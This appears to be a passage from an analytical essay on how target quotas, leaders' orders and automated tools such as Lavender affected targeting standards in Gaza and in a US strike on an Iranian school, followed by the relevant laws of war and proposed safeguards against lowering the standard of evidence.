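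The order of 7 October 2023 made warnings optional, which clearly made a difference in the case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. In August 2014, the army phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023, it dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on his family's building and killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. The looser rules can explain his relatives' deaths, but a demand for more names cannot, because he had been a known commander for years.

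Globetrotter's *Bomb with Everything You Have* (2025) relays an account of pressure from the top by Nahum Barnea, a prominent Israeli columnist, who described a cabinet meeting on 9 October 2023 in a profile of the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. By Barnea's account, Halevi reported that the air force had attacked 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said he was "not interested in targets" and told him to take down houses.

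The retellings differ on the period the figure covers. Globetrotter gives 1,500 targets over the first two days, while Anzalone (2025), in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, gives 1,500 a day. The two-day version is more likely, because the army's own total for the first five days was 2,687 targets. At 1,500 a day, the count would have passed that total before the end of the second day.

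Both retellings come from outlets strongly opposed to the war, and neither includes a response from Netanyahu. Barnea's own account, in a profile of Halevi, also makes Halevi look restrained at a time when he and Netanyahu were on poor terms. These are reasons not to rely on the exact words. The general picture is easier to believe, because officials were saying similar things in public that week. On the evening of 9 October, IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari said that the army had used thousands of munitions in 24 hours in "destructive aerial operations". Three days later, *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon* (Limor, 2023) reported that officials planned to bomb thousands of targets and cause unprecedented damage, including to people who had previously enjoyed immunity.

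| Date | What changed or happened |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Officers may risk up to 20 civilians per strike and attack the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | Strikes in Gaza may together endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 9 October | Netanyahu reportedly asks why the army has not hit 5,000 targets |
| About 10 October | The army removes the limit of 500 a day |
| About two weeks into the war | The army approves Lavender's list for general use, according to +972 |
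| From November | The army halves the civilian-harm limit for junior fighters who pose no imminent threat |

The first order came two days before the cabinet meeting, so Netanyahu's outburst can't have caused it. A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at risk and feared an invasion from Lebanon as well. The outburst could have contributed to the removal of the daily limit about a day later, but no source connects the two.

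That daily limit could have worked like a production goal. It allowed 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians, or 100 strikes that each endangered five. Military officials said it was meant to cap the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the limit lasted only two days.

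The orders explain the heavier bombing and much of the civilian harm, but they explain mistakes about who was a militant less well. An officer who is allowed to risk 20 civilian lives to kill a Hamas fighter still has to establish that the target is one, and no reported part of the 7 October order relaxed that requirement.

### When the list never ends

One officer told +972 that after a failed strike he moved on to the next target because the list was so long. If commanders know that there is always another target, they may plan a campaign that keeps striking new ones, and automation would then have created the demand for targets that it was supposed to meet.

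Anthropologist Lucy Suchman writes in an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that the bombardment of Gaza shifted the case for AI in targeting from precision to speeding up destruction. She cites Hagari's statement that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". She also argues that once an army has paid for large systems that gather and process data, it wants to base its decisions on that data, however doubtful the inferences.

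The history of Unit 8200 supports this second point. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, according to one person quoted by The New Zealand Herald. The unit had also cut its Arabic language specialists. With fewer linguists, fewer people can listen to a doubtful phone call a second time, so relying on the score becomes the easy choice even if nobody demands more targets.

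But Suchman's essay mostly describes strategy driving the use of software. In her account, the decision to bomb more freely created the need for "an unbroken stream of candidate targets." The timing supports her. The army widened its target definition on the first day of the war, before the prepared list ran low and about two weeks before it approved Lavender's names for general use. B. also said that the army decided to attack junior fighters at home and then found that it lacked names. The army may have made that decision because it knew its software could supply the names, but no officer has said so.

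The later pace of the bombing is also hard to explain by the supply of names alone. The army fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. It fired fewer in the next eight months combined, or less than about 125 a day. From November, the army began to save ammunition and tightened some of its rules amid international protest. By then there were also fewer buildings left to hit, and Israeli troops were inside Gaza. Whatever the reasons, commanders could evidently slow the bombing while there were still names on Lavender's list.

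Automation more plausibly helped keep the bombing going after the old target bank ran low. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target and had to keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target, according to The New Zealand Herald. At that pace, the army would have had to slow its attacks or bomb places that were not on any list. If Barnea's account is right, the prime minister preferred the second option.

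### The military case for volume

The army's defenders argue that the target list is long because the enemy is large. Israel estimates that Hamas has about 30,000 members, and an accurate list would also include rocket launchers, weapons stores and tunnel entrances, bringing it to tens of thousands of entries. On this view, an army that found only 50 targets a year would be failing at its job, and a commander would have good reason to ask his analysts for more.

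The army told the New York Times that the war was "unprecedented and hardly comparable to other theaters of hostilities worldwide", because of the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the fighters hiding among civilians. It said these conditions affected which targets it chose and which precautions were feasible. This is a serious legal argument, because the law requires an army to take feasible precautions but does not define exactly what those are. JINSA's humanitarian argument for speed also applies. Blaise Misztal told the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, "the shorter a war is going to be", with fewer casualties.

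Some of the demand came from the battlefield. According to Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024), about 7,000 of the 29,000 targets that the air force attacked in Gaza, almost a quarter, were hit in "lightning strikes", which troops requested because of an immediate threat or urgent need. Troops under fire have reason to request a strike whether or not there is a target directorate or a daily quota.

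Noah Sylvia argues in an article for RUSI that Israel was well placed to use software for greater accuracy, because it had about as complete a picture of Gaza as an army can get in modern combat. He concludes that the army instead used its systems "to expand and expedite its target cycle". He names pressure to produce targets as one likely reason for the shallow reviews, along with tired analysts and too much trust in the machine.

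Sylvia's best evidence is that the army seemed not to learn from its mistakes. An army that needed many targets but also wanted accurate ones would check its results and correct its systems, and he found no sign that Israel was doing this. The New York Times later reported something similar. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed when it reviewed strikes, which left officers almost no way to tell whether their estimates were accurate.

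The argument about feasible precautions has a related weakness, because the army controlled much of the pace. Officers could sometimes hack a target's phone to hear who was near him, or trace the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for this because the army was pursuing so many targets. An hour is too long when a rocket crew is about to fire, but when the target was a junior fighter asleep at home, officers lacked the hour mainly because commanders wanted so many other men the same night.

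Misztal's prediction of a shorter war now looks doubtful. In March 2025, Israeli lawmakers wrote that Hamas had 25,000 armed fighters and Islamic Jihad another 5,000, according to Globetrotter. They blamed the ceasefire for letting the groups regroup, and Hamas had presumably recruited new members. Still, after almost 18 months and tens of thousands of targets, the reported force was not much smaller than the one Israel had set out to destroy. This doesn't prove Misztal wrong about speed in general, because nobody can say how long a slower campaign would have lasted.

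A large enemy is a military reason to want many correct nominations, but it doesn't justify a lower threshold that mostly adds men who aren't fighters.

### Records that could settle it

The army could distinguish between these four explanations by comparing the kind of logs that would test B.'s claim with the number of targets each unit was supposed to deliver on the same day.

| If this was the main cause | The threshold would | The rejection rate would |
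|---|---|---|
| The count | Fall on days when a unit was short of its number | Fall on the same days |
| Leaders' orders | Fall in all units when an order changed | Fall then and stay low |
| Automation | Stay the same while new tools added names | Fall gradually as staff got used to the tools |
| Military need | Stay the same while the list followed the fighting | Stay level, or rise as the clear cases ran out |

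Real files would probably show a mixture. For instance, if an order had set the daily numbers, the first two rows would be hard to tell apart without seeing the order.

The public has only B.'s testimony about the threshold and nothing at all about rejections. The army's daily summaries count what it attacked. The IDF's summary for 16 October 2023 mentions "hundreds of additional military and administrative targets" in 24 hours, without saying how many proposals analysts had turned down. (The word "administrative" is interesting in itself, since it suggests that the army was openly counting parts of Hamas's government among its targets.)

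The dates of changed orders are the best documented of the three. The New York Times reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content, and the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. This evidence favors the explanation from leaders' orders, but partly because such orders are more likely to be written down. A command writes down a civilian-harm limit because hundreds of officers have to apply it, whereas a superior can ask for more names without putting the request in writing.

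Political instructions may be harder to recover than military ones. Netanyahu's aides ordered the military to stop using a device that traditionally recorded generals' meetings, according to New York Times findings cited in The Times of Israel's *As mistrust in security establishment peaked, PM had IDF chief patted down*. The Times of Israel also cites a Channel 13 report that Netanyahu held a meeting without a stenographer four days after the Hamas attack, about striking Hezbollah's leaders. Barnea described a different meeting, and a transcript of that one may exist.

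### How a leader's wish becomes a finding

The leaders' orders and the count could easily have worked together. The order of 7 October allowed officers to attack junior fighters at home but did not oblige them to, and a daily number to meet would give them a reason to do it. Under the old rules, a daily number would have achieved little, because a unit that could propose only senior commanders would soon have run out of them, regardless of pressure from superiors.

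A leader in this arrangement never has to call a particular man a militant. He can ask why the army has hit so few targets. His chief of staff answers that there aren't enough approved ones, which is a reason for restraint but also makes it clear to everyone present that the number of approved targets has to rise. Further down, someone gives an intelligence unit a number to aim for. An analyst who is short of that number in the evening opens the file of a man with a middling score and has to decide whether one suspicious phone contact is enough to call him a militant. If the analyst decides it is, the finding is his own, and his superiors can truthfully say they never told him what to conclude.

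The leader's preference affects the result because the analyst faces different consequences for his two possible mistakes. If he rejects a real militant, he is still one name short of his quota. If he approves a civilian, he meets the quota, and the army will probably never discover the mistake because it rarely investigates whom a strike killed. Even an honest analyst can therefore approve most doubtful cases.

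No published evidence links Netanyahu's demand to the daily numbers that officers were given. Even if he had said nothing on 9 October, the old target bank would have run low within days and units would have needed new names. The instruction that gave those units their numbers is missing from the public record. It would show who chose the numbers and whether they were based on a count of the enemy or on the pace of bombing that the leaders wanted.

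## What could stop a count from lowering the standard?

No rule in the law of armed conflict limits how many targets a commander may ask for. The law regulates each attack, mainly through Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out not to be. In case of doubt, Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that a house or school is not serving the enemy's operations. Articles 51 and 57 set out the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians.

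Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Protocol, but customary law binds both. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, treats the duty to verify and the definition of a military objective as customary law. Proportionality is also customary, and both armies include it in their rules.

The rule on doubt is less settled. The Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that an attacker who is unsure about a person must carefully assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, which is weaker than a presumption of civilian status. For buildings, the study records an Israeli view that the presumption applies only when the commander's doubt is significant. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that custom contained any such presumption, but since revising the manual in 2023 it has told commanders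 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court held in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings that the army carries a heavy burden of proof about a target's identity and activity, and must investigate afterwards whether it identified the target correctly.

Even the lenient Israeli reading would rule out many of the names that a lower threshold adds. In the invented case of 500,000 people, only 43 percent of the names added when the threshold was first lowered were members of the armed group. An officer who knew only that a man came from that batch would have to consider him more likely a civilian than a fighter. But the officer sees one file and a score, and if the last accuracy figure he was given was 92 percent, he may honestly feel no doubt.

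Mistakes about identity also distort judgments of proportionality. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and each kills five bystanders, as estimated in the target's file. If 92 of the targets were fighters, 508 civilians died, or about 5.5 for each fighter. If only 43 were fighters, 557 civilians died, or about 13 for each fighter, although the estimate in every file was still five. Proportionality isn't a fixed ratio, but a commander can't weigh an attack properly without knowing how likely the target is to be a fighter.

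### Can a commander make checking infeasible?

A commander who demands 500 targets a day can argue that he has broken no rule, because he wants 500 lawful targets and his analysts are free to reject unlawful ones. "Feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an army at war doesn't have to check a target as a court would. Every army has limited staff because of choices it made earlier. If a shortage of its own making never counted as a circumstance, any army could be in breach simply for hiring too few analysts.

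The argument against a commander who sets a pace his staff can't match starts from the wording of Article 57, which applies to people who plan attacks as well as to those who carry them out. His plan created the shortage of time. According to Just Security, the duty of constant care for civilians applies throughout planning, not only when somebody approves a strike.

Both arguments are partly right. A commander mostly has to accept the size of his staff on the first day of a war, but he decides how many targets to ask them for that week. A fair test would be what he would have lost by asking for fewer. If a missile battery would have fired on a city, the hurry was a real military circumstance. If he would only have reported 400 targets instead of 500, he could feasibly have had the names checked. This is an argument from the treaty's wording rather than settled law, and a court would also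 need evidence of the pace he set, which may be hard to find if officers gave the orders only orally.

### The legal analyses of Minab

Just Security published its analysis early, when investigators had preliminarily blamed old data and the public did not yet know about the warnings in the target database. (It gives the number of missiles as three, while later reports give it as two.) The analysis treats whether the strike was unlawful and whether anyone committed a crime as separate questions.

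The school was a civilian building, so attacking it violated the rule against attacking civilian objects. The American position allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. According to the analysis, commanders can act only on what they know, but a sincere belief is not enough if it is negligent, and failing to verify the target would be a separate violation. The building was fixed, the data was years old, and ordinary satellite images showed the change, so it is hard to argue that everything feasible was done to verify the target. The military lawyers who review targets at each level could not have caught the mistake, because they would have worked from the same outdated classification.

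On the second question, Just Security concludes that the known facts didn't amount to a war crime under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which requires intent and knowledge. The United States is not a party to that treaty either. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, since a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. It considers a commander unlikely to be personally liable unless someone had specifically warned him about the wrong classification.

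CNN's July report weakens this last point but doesn't overturn it. The warnings were in both the Pentagon's old target database and its planned replacement, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A warning that a file is old gives a commander a specific reason to check, even though it doesn't identify the building as a school. It also makes it harder for him to argue afterwards that nobody had told him.

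The UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding that the United States had attacked the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered such recklessness a war crime. Human Rights Watch also held in its March statement, *Iran* (2026), that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The disagreement with Just Security is therefore partly about law, because the Rome Statute sets a higher bar, and partly about what commanders knew. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of criminal proof. It also reported that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That is hard to reconcile with reports attributing the strike to an old database entry,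 unless someone used the new intelligence to confirm the old entry.

None of these analyses deals directly with the demand for a large opening attack. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) say the order left less time to finalise targets, and the government could cite this to explain why full checks were not feasible. The excuse is weak for this building, because an analyst could have looked at a recent satellite image in minutes. It is stronger for the whole list, because checking hundreds of old entries before a fixed date may have been impossible. But commanders could have left the unchecked entries out of the first day's attack.

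### Laws against police quotas

The simplest remedy for a harmful quota or count is to ban its use, as several American states have done for their police. California forbids agencies from setting arrest quotas for enforcing its vehicle laws or using the number of arrests or tickets as the only criterion for promotion. New York forbids police employers from punishing officers for missing ticket quotas and, since 2010, arrest or stop quotas. Illinois bars departments from requiring a set number of tickets or comparing officers by how many they write.

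The Illinois law also shows how to get around such a ban. It lets a department evaluate its officers by "points of contact", which include traffic stops and arrests. A supervisor who wants more activity can ask for more stops instead of more tickets.

New York's ban on police quotas did not prevent a dispute over them, because a supervisor doesn't have to name a number to ask an officer why he is less active than his colleagues. In 2017 New York City agreed to pay up to $75 million to settle a class action alleging that quota pressure had led officers to issue hundreds of thousands of summonses without legal grounds. The city denied having quotas, and the settlement doesn't prove that it had them. State bans also don't restrain federal agencies such as ICE.

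In 1998 Congress did something similar for tax collectors by passing a law that barred the Internal Revenue Service from giving staff quotas or evaluating them by their enforcement results. Seizures of taxpayers' property fell from about 10,000 a year to fewer than 200 within two years. The law also gave taxpayers new rights and threatened staff with dismissal for certain kinds of misconduct, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to the ban on quotas. The fall also doesn't show whether the service dropped mainly unjustified seizures or mainly justified ones. An army considering a ban on target quotas would need to know this about its targets, and would have to measure precision to find out.

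### Rules that protect the standard directly

An army could protect the standard of evidence without banning the count, and let the count rise or fall. Each of these six rules blocks at least one easy way to raise output.

| Measure | What it blocks | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, with output free to vary | Lowering the threshold | Retrain the software so that more people score above it |
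| New accuracy sample after every change | Widening the definition, or relying on an old figure | Let checkers count clerks as fighters |
| Samples from the newest names only | Hiding weak names in a good average | Mix strong names into every batch |
| Recorded and rewarded rejections | Approving names to save time | Nominate obvious mistakes so that there is something to reject |
| Vetting staff tied to volume | Giving each name less time | Count untrained staff as vetters |
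| Expiry of old entries | Filling the list with unchecked files | Renew entries in bulk |

None of them restricts the civilian-harm limit, which leaders can raise with a single order.

A fixed score threshold is easy to state, but a score of 80 may mean something different after developers retrain the software. It would be safer to fix the precision required among the lowest-scoring names on the list and set the threshold to meet it. The reporting on Lavender describes a threshold that officers moved, so it offers no comparison with a period when they weren't allowed to change it.

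The second rule, a new sample after every change, has some precedent. The Israeli army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand before approving the list for general use, and the FBI traced a sample of the NSA's tips in 2006. Both checks produced a useful figure, but the FBI's came more than four years after the first tips, and no source describes a second sample for Lavender after officers lowered the threshold. Checking 300 names for an hour each would take 30 analysts one ten-hour day, which an army short of analysts would not want to repeat every week. To prevent the generous counting in the table, the definition of a fighter should be written down before the check, and someone outside the unit should do the counting.

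Sampling only the newest names takes much less time, because a sharp fall in precision shows up even in a very small sample. Suppose an army draws 20 of the latest names and accepts the batch only if at least 16 prove correct. A batch that is 90 percent correct will pass about 96 times in 100. One that is 43 percent correct, as in the invented case after the first loosening, will pass less than once in a thousand. At an hour per name, the check takes two analyst-days. A batch that is 75 percent correct will still pass about four times in ten, so an army that wanted to catch smaller declines would need larger samples. Sampling by score rather than by date would stop a unit from holding back strong names to improve a weak batch. Even a careful review of a file can establish only whether the intelligence supports the nomination, and the intelligence itself may be wrong.

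The Department of Homeland Security has tried recording rejections. In one year, its reviewers cancelled nearly a third of the unclassified drafts from fusion centres, and the record let the Senate see how much of the output was useless. Recording rejections evidently did not stop officers from filing poor drafts, but they could presumably still get credit for filing. An army could also reward people for rejecting bad nominations, but simply counting their rejections would create a second quota. Airports have a better method, in which software inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of luggage and supervisors see how many each screener catches. An army could similarly put files on known civilians among its nominations. Analysts would learn to spot badly made fakes, so the army would have to use real cases that earlier analysts had ruled out, which it can do only if it has kept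 the files.

US Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the campaign with the largest target list in decades, although the command later refilled a handful of the posts, Straight Arrow News reports. A full team might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners had also decided not to involve the team, and that it was unclear whether its review would have raised questions about the site. A rule tying the number of vetting staff to the number of targets therefore needs a second rule that no target goes forward until the team has seen it.

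### An expiry date that blocks

Minab is the clearest case for the last measure. The target database already marked old entries, but commanders could approve them anyway. With a real expiry date, an entry would drop off the list until a named officer had looked at recent evidence and renewed it. A careless officer could still renew 200 files in an hour, but the log would record that he had done so and that he had renewed the entry for the school.

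The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that American analysts began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, using new satellite images they had requested, and that the work took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it. A strict expiry date could therefore remove a large part of a country's list at once. Commanders would then face great pressure to grant exceptions, so the rule would work only if analysts renewed entries steadily in peacetime, when nobody is asking for targets.

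Software, such as Palantir's new tools for re-checking targets, can make renewal easier. Some targeting experts also hope for an automatic comparison with public maps, which would probably have flagged the Minab school because it had been online for years, but would not help a man whose only listing is a phone number.

The expiry rule should also apply only to targets. The same American database holds the no-strike lists of protected places, and if those entries expired too, a hospital could lose its protection because an analyst on leave had not renewed its entry. Outdated no-strike entries need correcting, as the one with the Chinese embassy's former address in Belgrade did, but they should stay on the list until someone corrects them.

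### Soldiers' lives and fleeting targets

The best objection to these safeguards is that slow checking can get the army's own soldiers killed. A rocket crew may fire and drive off within minutes. In the invented case, moving from the strict threshold to the loosest one adds 2,500 real members of the armed group, some of whom might otherwise kill soldiers. On the first day in Iran, planners wanted to paralyse the country's forces before they could respond, and a delay could have led to American deaths.

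The law already allows for part of this, because much less is feasible for a platoon under fire than for a planner with three weeks. Troops in contact with the enemy could therefore request strikes outside all six rules. The exemption would need its own audit, since a unit short of targets would be tempted to call ordinary ones urgent. Only about a quarter of the Israeli air force's early targets in Gaza were urgent requests of this kind, so urgency is a weaker argument for exempting the rest.

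In Iran the objection applies even less to the targets that went unchecked. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That was a sensible order for people with too little time. The entries with the oldest evidence were therefore mostly places that could not move, so commanders could have struck the checked targets on the first day and the others as analysts cleared them. Some fixed sites, such as a command bunker, are still urgent because the people inside may leave, but analysts could have checked those first.

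These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a careful army will sometimes let a real fighter go, and he may kill someone. People disagree morally about how much risk soldiers should accept to avoid killing civilians, and better procedures can't settle that. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, a general who soon became head of Israeli military intelligence, argued that a state should put its soldiers' safety before the safety of people who live near terrorists in territory it doesn't control. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same risks for those people as they would for their own citizens.

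Even on Kasher and Yadlin's view, a force gains nothing from killing a man who was never a fighter. In the invented case, the last loosening of the standard adds 8,350 names, of which only 1,000 are members. The army would have to use bombs, aircraft and analysts' time on all 8,350, and the soldiers it hopes to protect might need those resources elsewhere.
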